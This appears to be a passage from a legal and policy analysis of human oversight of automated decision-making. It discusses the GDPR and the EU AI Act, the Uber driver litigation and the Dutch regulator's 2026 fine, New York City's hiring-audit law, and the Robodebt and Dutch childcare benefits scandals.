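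Crootof and colleagues want legislators to regulate the whole system of people, software and organisation, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They also want legislators to specify the person's role, and they list nine possibilities, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

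According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), a person who oversees a system to prevent harm is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means the overseer can change the outcome, so a recruiter whose tool has already sent the rejections lacks it. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and deal with it. Self-control means being in command of one's actions, which an exhausted overseer may not be. Having fitting intentions means being willing to make the effort, which a manager who earns a bonus for quick hiring may not be. The AI Act's design requirements mainly concern power and knowledge, and the Act leaves fatigue and motivation to deployers under their general duty to support overseers.

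The definition gives an employer a useful list of things to check but no threshold. Sterz and colleagues say the necessary level of knowledge and power varies with the context. The caseworker in the numerical example has the power to override and seems sober and conscientious, so the increase in errors must come from insufficient epistemic access. An agency would learn this only by measuring the caseworker's hit and false-alarm rates, not by asking about training or job titles.

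A small study shows how hard it is to meet the conditions even in a familiar task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 82 student answers that an AI had graded, along with sample solutions and 20 minutes to check the grades, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The study had only four groups of three people and did not compare how many errors each approach caught, but their preference makes sense because a reviewer helps most where the errors are concentrated.

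### Proof before use, and planning for failure

Green would make institutions show that oversight works before they use a system. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. It would have to rule out uses that violate basic rights, consider how much discretion the decision requires and show that the algorithm is reliable for that purpose. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide largely or entirely alone when the decision needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In other cases, people should decide by default, and the agency would need evidence that the algorithm improves their decisions.

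The agency would collect that evidence through experiments, first with lay people, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the system, for example by checking whether they override it differently for different racial groups.

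Under the proposal, the welfare agency would test caseworkers on old files with known outcomes and calculate both rates. That would reveal the 475 spoiled decisions before they affected anyone. But if the agency rejected the combination because of Green's test, and caseworkers alone made 1,200 errors, claimants would be worse off than with the combination. Green's scheme could avoid this by letting the software decide alone if the benefit rules leave little discretion. In the EU, the agency would then need a law that authorises the automation under Article 22 of the GDPR. Small municipalities might be unable to pay for the experiments, though several that buy the same software could share one.

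In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that institutions should plan for some overseers to fail, whatever the tests show, because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He takes the idea from democratic theory. Constitutions limit officials' terms, divide their powers and let courts review what they do, rather than relying on them to be honest and capable. Laux derives six principles for AI oversight from this, including that overseers should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and share decisions with others.

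He also distinguishes between overseers who must take part before any decision is made and those who correct decisions the system has already made. A recruiter who must approve each shortlist is in the first group, and the main risk is that they approve without thinking. A recruiter who reviews complaints is in the second group and may never see the worst cases. An employer would need different checks for each, such as inserting test cases for the first and sampling unchallenged rejections for the second.

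The last row of the table shows that shared decisions can help, since the second caseworker removed 95% of the false alarms. But the second caseworker also blocked 120 of the 200 corrections, so the agency would miss more errors in exchange for introducing fewer new ones. Laux's principles are normative, and he does not test whether overseers who serve limited terms catch more errors. His principles could still be useful alongside Green's experiments, because a caseworker who performs well in a test may become less careful after a year of routine work.

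### Dignity and accountability

Supporters of human involvement can accept this evidence and reply that accuracy was never the only reason to involve people. Crootof and colleagues point out that a legislator may want a person in a system for other reasons, even if the system performs somewhat worse. One such reason is dignity. The strong version of this argument holds that a significant decision by software alone treats someone as an object, so a human decision shows respect simply because a human made it. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the person matters because of what they do, such as listening to the claimant, considering unusual circumstances or giving reasons that the claimant can dispute.

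Crootof and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which participants considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. The source of the data had a much greater influence on their judgments. Perceived legitimacy is also weak support for human oversight if a reviewer who rubber-stamps decisions can produce it.

In the welfare example, the strong version would require the agency to keep the caseworker even though 275 more people would receive a wrong decision. Someone who loses their housing because of a caseworker's mistake has also had their dignity injured. The weaker version can avoid most of this harm, because the agency can hear those who object without having a person reconsider all 10,000 decisions. Suppose 300 people ask for a review and the software was wrong in 100 of their cases. At the same rates as before, the caseworker fixes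 40 decisions and spoils 10. The total number of errors falls to 470, although people who were wrongly refused and did not complain get no help.

A caseworker can be accountable for a decision only if they had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise, so critics worry about organisations that shift blame to powerless reviewers. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. Formally naming a reviewer as responsible does not make them feel responsible or take more care. But according to research that *Computer Says No* (2021) reviews, people examine a decision more thoroughly when they really control it and expect to answer for it. Real accountability may therefore also improve accuracy.

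The dignity argument fits Article 22(3) of the GDPR best, since that provision gives people a hearing whether or not the reviewer makes fewer errors than the software. It is a weaker defence of Article 14 of the AI Act, which aims to reduce risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider could still invoke dignity, which is itself a fundamental right under the EU Charter. But Article 14 also calls for effective oversight, and an overseer who adds 275 errors to a benefits system creates risks to the rights of people who lose their benefits.

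## Enforcement and remedies

An agency whose caseworkers approve every automated result without reading it may be breaking the law, but it has little reason to change unless someone can make it. How enforceable a duty is depends on whether anyone can detect a breach, who can bring a case, what they must prove, and what follows if they succeed. A weakness in any of these can make the others irrelevant. For example, a job applicant who never learns that software ranked her will not know to complain, however large the possible fine. A driver may have the right to sue but be unable to show how the software reached its decision.

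On paper, the GDPR provides for enforcement fairly well. Anyone can complain to a data protection authority free of charge or sue the controller, and a non-profit organisation can do either for people who ask it to. The authority can demand documents, order changes and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Only a court can award compensation, and the claimant must show that the breach caused damage. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have used most of these routes since 2020.

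### The French complaint and the Amsterdam rulings

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, filed a complaint about Uber with the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, transfers of their data outside the EU and automated decisions to disconnect them. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads the investigation. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands.

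*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes three rulings from March 2021 in cases that drivers brought in Amsterdam. In one, drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud asked for the logic behind the decisions. Uber replied that its software only raised a signal and that a risk team then decided. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*, two members of the team had to agree. The drivers did not contest Uber's description, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found no solely automated decision and refused the request, without examining how carefully the team worked.

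In the other two cases, drivers wanted data that would help them prove they were employees. The court held that they had not shown that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers affected them significantly, and held the same about Ola's earnings profiles, fraud detection and allocation of trips. But when Ola's software classed a ride as invalid, it deducted money from the driver, which affected the driver's rights under the contract. Ola therefore had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed that no European court had recognised such a right before, and admitted that they had expected the GDPR's provisions to remain without practical effect.

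On 14 April 2021 the same court published a judgment that treated Uber's deactivations as solely automated and ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). *Court tells Uber to reinstate five UK drivers sacked by automated process* (Butler, 2021) reports the drivers' argument that Uber had relied on mistaken information from its technology and had given them no proper evidence. Uber had not taken part in the case, so the court gave judgment by default. The court had published opposite findings about the same kind of decision within five weeks, and in each case the losing side had not answered the other's account.

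The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the facts more closely in April 2023. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the court ruled on the three March cases together and granted most of the drivers' requests for information. The court required Uber to show that humans were involved in the deactivations, and Uber failed to do so. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the risk team worked in Kraków and that the court had no example of the team contacting a driver after a warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to close the account permanently. Uber's trade secrets did not justify refusing the information altogether.

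The two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom, did not immediately receive an explanation after winning their case against Uber. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber still argued that more disclosure would endanger its trade secrets and that people had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. A daily penalty has one advantage over a one-time fine here, because the company pays more the longer it withholds the information.

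### The Dutch fine of August 2026

The French complaint led to three fines from the Dutch authority. It imposed €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. In its third decision, dated 17 August 2026, it imposed €824,990,000 over automated decisions.

The authority found that Uber's software had tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. The software suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently closed those whose ratings stayed low. The authority said there had been no human assessment and that Uber had not sufficiently told drivers about the automation. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's statement that Uber "has now stopped the violations".

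Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, which works out to about €6.5 million per driver. But those 126 drivers represent one year and one ground for deactivation, and the authority has not published how many drivers the software suspended in total.

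The GDPR also ties the maximum fine to a company's turnover rather than to the number of people it harmed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion and the fine was 46% of that.

Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) confirmed in November that Uber has appealed. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, an appeal would test the factual dispute over permanent deactivations. If Uber wins that dispute, the court would still have to decide whether temporary suspensions, which cost drivers a few days' income, affect them as seriously as Article 22 requires. That is a closer question than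 whether permanent exclusion does.

The regulator found what the district court had missed in 2021, probably in part because it could investigate Uber's systems itself and did not have to rely on what four drivers knew to dispute. Its decision came six years after the first complaint and about four years after the conduct ended. The fine goes to the state, so a driver who lost income has to claim damages separately.

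### When a deployer refuses to explain

Suppose an employer in Munich ignores a rejected applicant's request for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, once the right has practical effect from December 2027. The Act has no court procedure of its own for enforcing the right. Under Article 85 she can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work, but she is not entitled to a decision on her case. Under the GDPR, by contrast, she can take a data protection authority to court if it fails to deal with her complaint.

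Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed duties, including those of deployers under Article 26, but the list omits the right to an explanation in Article 86. Member states can set penalties for other breaches, so the penalty for refusing an explanation may vary between countries. An applicant who is refused can go to a national court, or rely on the GDPR if software alone decided her case. If the deployer is a public authority, she can also challenge the decision for lack of reasons.

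In MediaLaws' *The AI Act's Right to Explanation*, the legal scholar Simona Demkova argues that the right is weak even when the deployer gives an explanation, because Article 86 does not mention the provider. Her example is ETIAS, the EU's system for authorising travel by visitors who need no visa. An immigration officer could explain a refusal by saying that a search in ETIAS led to it and that someone manually verified the result. This would probably satisfy Article 86, but the officer cannot know whether the result came from discriminatory profiling, and only the body that designed the screening could find out.

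Demkova proposes reading Article 86 together with the provider's duties and the duty of public authorities to give reasons, so that officers would have to ask the provider before they answer. The article's words "clear and meaningful" give her reading some support. But the article requires an explanation only of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a court might consider the officer's answer enough. Making the deployer the only contact does help rejected job applicants, who usually know which employer turned them down but not who built its software. A duty on providers to answer deployers' questions about individual cases would preserve this benefit. The Act currently leaves much of this to contracts between companies.

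The applicant may want the explanation as evidence that the tool discriminated. Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act may be easier to use than Article 22 of the GDPR, both in its conditions and in the information it provides. Neither article guarantees disclosure. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

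EU equality law somewhat lightens a claimant's burden of proof. If the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had rejected twice without an interview. It held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or why, but that a court could consider the company's refusal to tell her when deciding whether the facts suggested discrimination. An employer that ignores an Article 86 request might therefore weaken its own defence.

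Proving that an organisation failed to check its system is easier than proving that the system discriminated. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police had breached equality law in their use of live facial recognition, because they had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software discriminated. Grozdanovski notes that nobody had presented concrete evidence that it did. Claimants can use an organisation's own records to prove that it breached a duty to test, but proving discriminatory results may require access to thousands of other people's cases.

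### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The AI Act also affects who must prove what, because under Article 40 a high-risk system is presumed to meet the Act's design requirements to the extent that it follows harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal. The Commission requests these standards from the European standards bodies and checks each one before listing it.

Suppose a standard required hiring tools to show recruiters the distribution of scores and let them reverse any result within 48 hours. A provider that built both functions could rely on the presumption of conformity. An authority that considered the oversight ineffective would have to show why, despite the provider's compliance with the standard. A provider that chose another design would itself have to demonstrate that the design meets Article 14. Providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity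 assessment themselves, with no outside body involved. The presumption does not cover the employer's duties under Article 26 or the GDPR.

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standards bodies would do the real rule-making under the Act. These bodies are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, and the European Parliament cannot veto their standards. Consumer groups and trade unions may take part, but few have the money or technical staff to do so for years. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that a technical committee should not make political choices, such as how many qualified applicants a tool may wrongly reject.

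Courts have partly answered the concern about control. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so it can interpret them. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards on toy safety, which the Commission had refused to release. An applicant should therefore be able to read the standard that her employer's software provider relied on, although she had no say in it.

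Supporters can also point out that a small company can learn very little from Article 14 alone about what "effectively" overseeing a tool involves. The presumption is rebuttable, and the Commission can decline to publish an inadequate standard. I find this persuasive for things like log formats, but the objection is stronger for acceptable error rates, because once a standard contains a figure, an authority with few specialists is unlikely to challenge a provider that meets it.

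### What happened under New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced a narrower law on hiring tools since July 2023. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Auditors calculate an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

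In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) studied compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Each employer decides whether its tool meets this test, and an employer that decides its tool is not covered does not have to say so publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers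 with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them.

Public enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one breach, while the auditors found at least 17 potential breaches among the same companies. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so the total penalty could grow, but only if someone detects the use.

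Colorado's new act gives a broader right to human review but leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. A court order limits enforcement in Colorado, where xAI has sued over the state's AI legislation. An order restraining the attorney general has a large effect under such a law because nobody else can bring a case while it lasts. The GDPR is less vulnerable to such an order because a person can go to court when the authority does not act.

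| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | Local Law 144 | Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a breach comes to light | Access requests, complaints, investigations | The person asks and gets no adequate answer | Missing audit or notice, which may also be lawful | Missing notice, or refusal of a review |
| Who can bring a case | The person, a non-profit organisation, the authority | The authority, after a complaint; the person, where national law allows | The city | The attorney general |
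| What they must show | A significant decision; the controller must then prove human involvement | Output from a high-risk system and a significant adverse decision | A tool that meets the city's narrow definition | Output that materially influenced the decision |
| What follows | Orders, fines of up to 4% of turnover, compensation | Penalties under national law | Up to $1,500 per violation | Action by the attorney general, within the limits of the court order |

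### The case for a right to contest

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that American law should let people challenge significant automated decisions about them. US proposals had concentrated on testing and auditing systems before use. Kaminski and Urban wanted to add an individual right based on due process, which requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them.

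The argument for a due process right against private companies begins with the purposes of due process, which include correcting errors, respecting the person and keeping power within legal limits. A company that uses software to decide on someone's loan or job can do harm comparable to the state's, but the constitutional guarantee binds only the state. If the same reasons apply, legislators should create a similar right against private decision-makers. A critic could accept these premises and still reject the conclusion, because companies are generally free to choose their customers and staff. The argument is therefore strongest where the law already restricts that freedom, as it does with discrimination and inaccurate credit records.

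Kaminski and Urban place rights to contest on two scales. One runs from fixed rules, with set steps and deadlines, to open standards such as "suitable measures". The other runs from rights that guarantee only a procedure to rights that also give the person grounds on which to win. Article 22(3) of the GDPR is an open standard and mostly procedural. If a bank refuses a borrower because of a missed payment that belongs to someone else, the article entitles her to have the refusal reconsidered but contains no test for when the bank must reverse it. American credit card law relies more on fixed rules and gives cardholders firmer grounds on which to win, since it defines billing errors and sets a deadline by which the card issuer must correct or explain them. Fixed rules are easier to enforce because a missed deadline is simple to prove, but they may work poorly for disputes over a judgment about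 someone's suitability for a job.

The main objection is that people cannot contest decisions they do not know about. Uber's drivers noticed when their accounts stopped working, but a job applicant whom a tool ranked 600th receives the same rejection as one whose application a recruiter read carefully. Even people who know about the software may not know their rights. PPC Land cites a 2026 survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. *Legal contestation of artificial intelligence-related decision-making in the United Kingdom* (Drake, Keller and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop where 33 lawyers, researchers and campaigners reported chronic problems with transparency and awareness. The participants nevertheless expected legal challenges to increase, and their discussions showed how individual cases can expose wider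 faults in governance.

The objection is therefore strong against relying on individual contestation alone, which Kaminski and Urban do not support, but weaker against the right itself. The right places little burden on an organisation when nobody uses it, and it can reveal errors that an audit of average results would miss.

### Acting together

Collective remedies let organisations supply the knowledge and money that individuals lack. In the French complaint, for example, an association combined the accounts of 171 drivers in one file, which led to three decisions. The GDPR also allows member states to let organisations act without a mandate from any particular person, which helps when people do not know that software scored them.

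Group claims for damages are another remedy. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which had helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action over the deactivations. A separate foundation, WIE International, has sued Uber over pay and the allocation of rides. According to its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the claim covers everyone who has driven for Uber at least once since 1 December 2020 in any of seven countries. The foundation alleges that Uber's software sets pay and offers rides without human involvement, in breach of Article 22.

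In 2021 individual drivers failed to convince the district court that ride matching significantly affected them. The foundation has tried to solve this problem of proof by pooling data obtained through access requests. Its economic consultants, Oxera, estimate that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year, as do 66.7% in the British data, with an average loss of £5,337. These are a claimant's preliminary figures, and earnings could have fallen for reasons other than the software. But no single driver could have produced them, so the individual right of access is much more useful when many people exercise it together.

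The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, takes some of the burden off such claimants. It requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, lets representatives bring proceedings on workers' behalf, and requires that courts can order platforms to disclose evidence. An applicant rejected by an ordinary employer's hiring tool has none of these protections. She also can't rely on the EU's directive on representative actions, which lists the AI Act among the laws it applies to but covers only consumers. Her best collective route may be a national equality body, because Article 77 of the AI Act gives authorities that protect fundamental rights two powers. They can request a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to have the system tested.

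## Effects on affected people and on responsibility

During the 2010s, welfare authorities in Australia and the Netherlands wrongly demanded money from very large numbers of people. In both countries, they received letters and could appeal or complain to an ombudsman. Official inquiries have established what the letters contained, what the officials did and why the demands continued for years.

### Robodebt

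Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

The software averaged income from tax records over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, for a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, and correctly reports no income for them. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, so it calculates an overpayment for each fortnight she received benefits. She owes nothing, because the law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight.

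A royal commission headed by the former judge Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how little the department told people. The letters asked them to check an income figure online but did not warn them that confirming it could create a debt. Many people confirmed it because it was their correct income for the year. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. Staff left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

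Former claimants often never saw the letters because the department used old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. If someone did not reply, the system averaged their income and could add a 10% penalty to the resulting debt. Those who replied had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had advised them to keep payslips for six months.

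Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payment dates. Robodebt covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace. The department could make the planned savings only by removing most of this work. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

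However, the lack of staff only partly explains the harm. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff raised debts from the same tax data when people did not respond. It later hired many temporary workers because the online system worked so badly, but the averaging continued. Officials who have to apply an unlawful rule will repeat its mistakes however carefully they read the file. Johnson (2023) reports anonymous submissions to the royal commission in which frontline staff said that they and their managers had known the debt recovery was illegal.

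### Why Robodebt lasted four years

By January 2017 the scheme was public knowledge, and newspapers were widely reporting its false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but officials gave him a false account of why their lawyers' 2014 warning about averaging no longer applied. In April 2017 he reported that he was satisfied with the accuracy of the debts, given the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

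Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. The department corrected the individual cases and did not appeal, but otherwise ignored the reasoning. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

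Two claimants finally forced a change by going to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the claimant's debt to zero, hoping to end the proceedings before a judge ruled on averaging. It also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, who confirmed in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, and the court declared in November that such data could not prove a debt. The minister had already announced the end of debts based solely on averaging.

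Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The scheme had cost the state A$565.2 million by the time of the royal commission's report, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*.

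### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the exact amount with the tax administration's benefits office afterwards. For years the office applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a parent had received €9,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the costs, the office could reclaim the whole €9,000. Many parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

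In 2014 the office stopped payments to families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven because it suspected the agency of fraud. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these families in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) and called it disproportionately harsh. The office had treated the parents as suspects without individual evidence against them. It repeatedly made parents send in documents without telling them which ones were missing, and some who later asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

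People were involved throughout. Fraud investigators chose which agencies to pursue, and officials decided to stop payments to whole groups of parents. From 2013 the office also used a machine-learning model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. A reviewer who knows only that a file is suspicious has reason to look for faults, and under the all-or-nothing rule parents could lose the whole benefit over a small one.

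The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration's model had used whether a person had Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021.

As in Australia, an in-house lawyer had warned about the problem. In March 2017 the legal adviser Sandra Palmen wrote that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Appeals also failed, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing rule as the correct reading of the law. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed legislators and judges as well as ministers and officials.

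The parents' lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter until the Council of State abandoned its interpretation in October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The Dutch case is therefore weak evidence that automation alone caused the harm, because the Eindhoven case began with investigators' suspicions, not a risk score, and people applied the harshest legal rule by hand. The Dutch case is stronger evidence that human involvement is not a safeguard in itself, since the parents dealt with officials and judges at every stage.

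### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the organisation and the public look for someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over the system. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation. She stresses that this can happen without anyone intending it.

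Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Early newspaper reports blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but engineers had designed the misleading control room, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the sequence.

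Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of drivers. Elish's concept concerns blame that is out of proportion to a person's control, so it can apply even when the operator is partly at fault.

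When a decision made with an automated system is wrong, the caseworker who approves hundreds of scores a day is likely to be blamed. If an appeal reveals the mistake, the agency can discipline the caseworker and leave the software and the workload as they are. EU data protection law limits this to some extent, because the agency, as controller, remains liable to the affected person whoever made the mistake, but the agency can still blame the caseworker internally.

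Elish's evidence consists of a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, so it cannot show how often this happens. In the Robodebt case, by contrast, most of the debts had no operator to blame, and ministers at first blamed the recipients, presenting the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money from undeserving people. Later inquiries placed responsibility much higher. The broadcaster SBS reported that a public service taskforce found two former department heads and ten other public servants had breached their code of conduct.

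The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people referred to it by the royal commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The agency did not refer either to prosecutors because it had too little admissible evidence and could not use their admissions in a criminal trial. An inquiry with the power to demand documents can thus trace responsibility beyond front-line staff. The royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents, far more than a single claimant's appeal would produce.

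### Humanwashing and the legitimation argument

The same reviewer can serve as reassurance before anything goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title word, by analogy with "greenwashing", for language that presents a system as favorably as possible without disclosing its possible downsides. They mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop".

Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "human in the loop" comes from robotics, where it has a clear meaning. Sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the motors, and a human supervisor can join that loop. Decisions about people usually have no such loop. A loan refusal, for example, is not sent back to the employer and the credit agency that supplied the data. The phrase therefore leaves open whether the person only receives information or can change the result.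 Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the claim.

Organisations have a legal motive for such language, since a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber's unproven account of its risk team resembles the practice, although the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accuse Uber of misleading anyone. The paper overstates the consequence when it suggests that people lose all GDPR protection once a human takes part. They lose the protections specific to automated decisions but keep others, such as the right of access to their data. The paper also does not measure how common humanwashing is.

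Wilson and colleagues also quote Green's objection that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". The argument assumes that an authority wants to use a system with serious faults, that a rule allows this if a person reviews the results, and that the person cannot reliably correct the faults. On these assumptions, the rule permits the use of a faulty system. Green also claims that the rule makes such use more likely, which further assumes that the authority would otherwise have given up the system.

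This last premise is hard to test, and Robodebt counts partly against it, because the department removed the human reviewers and went ahead anyway. However, the case supports a broader version of the argument. The Ombudsman's favourable report protected the scheme for more than two years, because this weak external review gave ministers an answer to their critics that they would not have had without it.

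Defenders of human oversight reply that without a human, nobody would be answerable for the decision. This reply is weak if "answerable" means legally liable, because the Australian state paid refunds and compensation for decisions in which hardly any official had taken part, and a controller is liable under the GDPR whether or not it employs reviewers. It is much stronger if "answerable" means that the affected person can speak to someone who has to respond and can change the result. Robodebt's recipients often had no such person. An agency could provide one for complaints without claiming that their presence makes the software safe. If it did make that claim, Green's proposal for proof before use would still apply.

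### Whether people see the decisions as fair

Explanations and human involvement might make people consider a decision fairer. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* by asking 267 participants to judge a fictional loan procedure, varying whether it included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Participants rated the information they received as fairer when it included an explanation, and the procedure as fairer when it included a way to contest the result. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect, though a study of this size could miss a small one.

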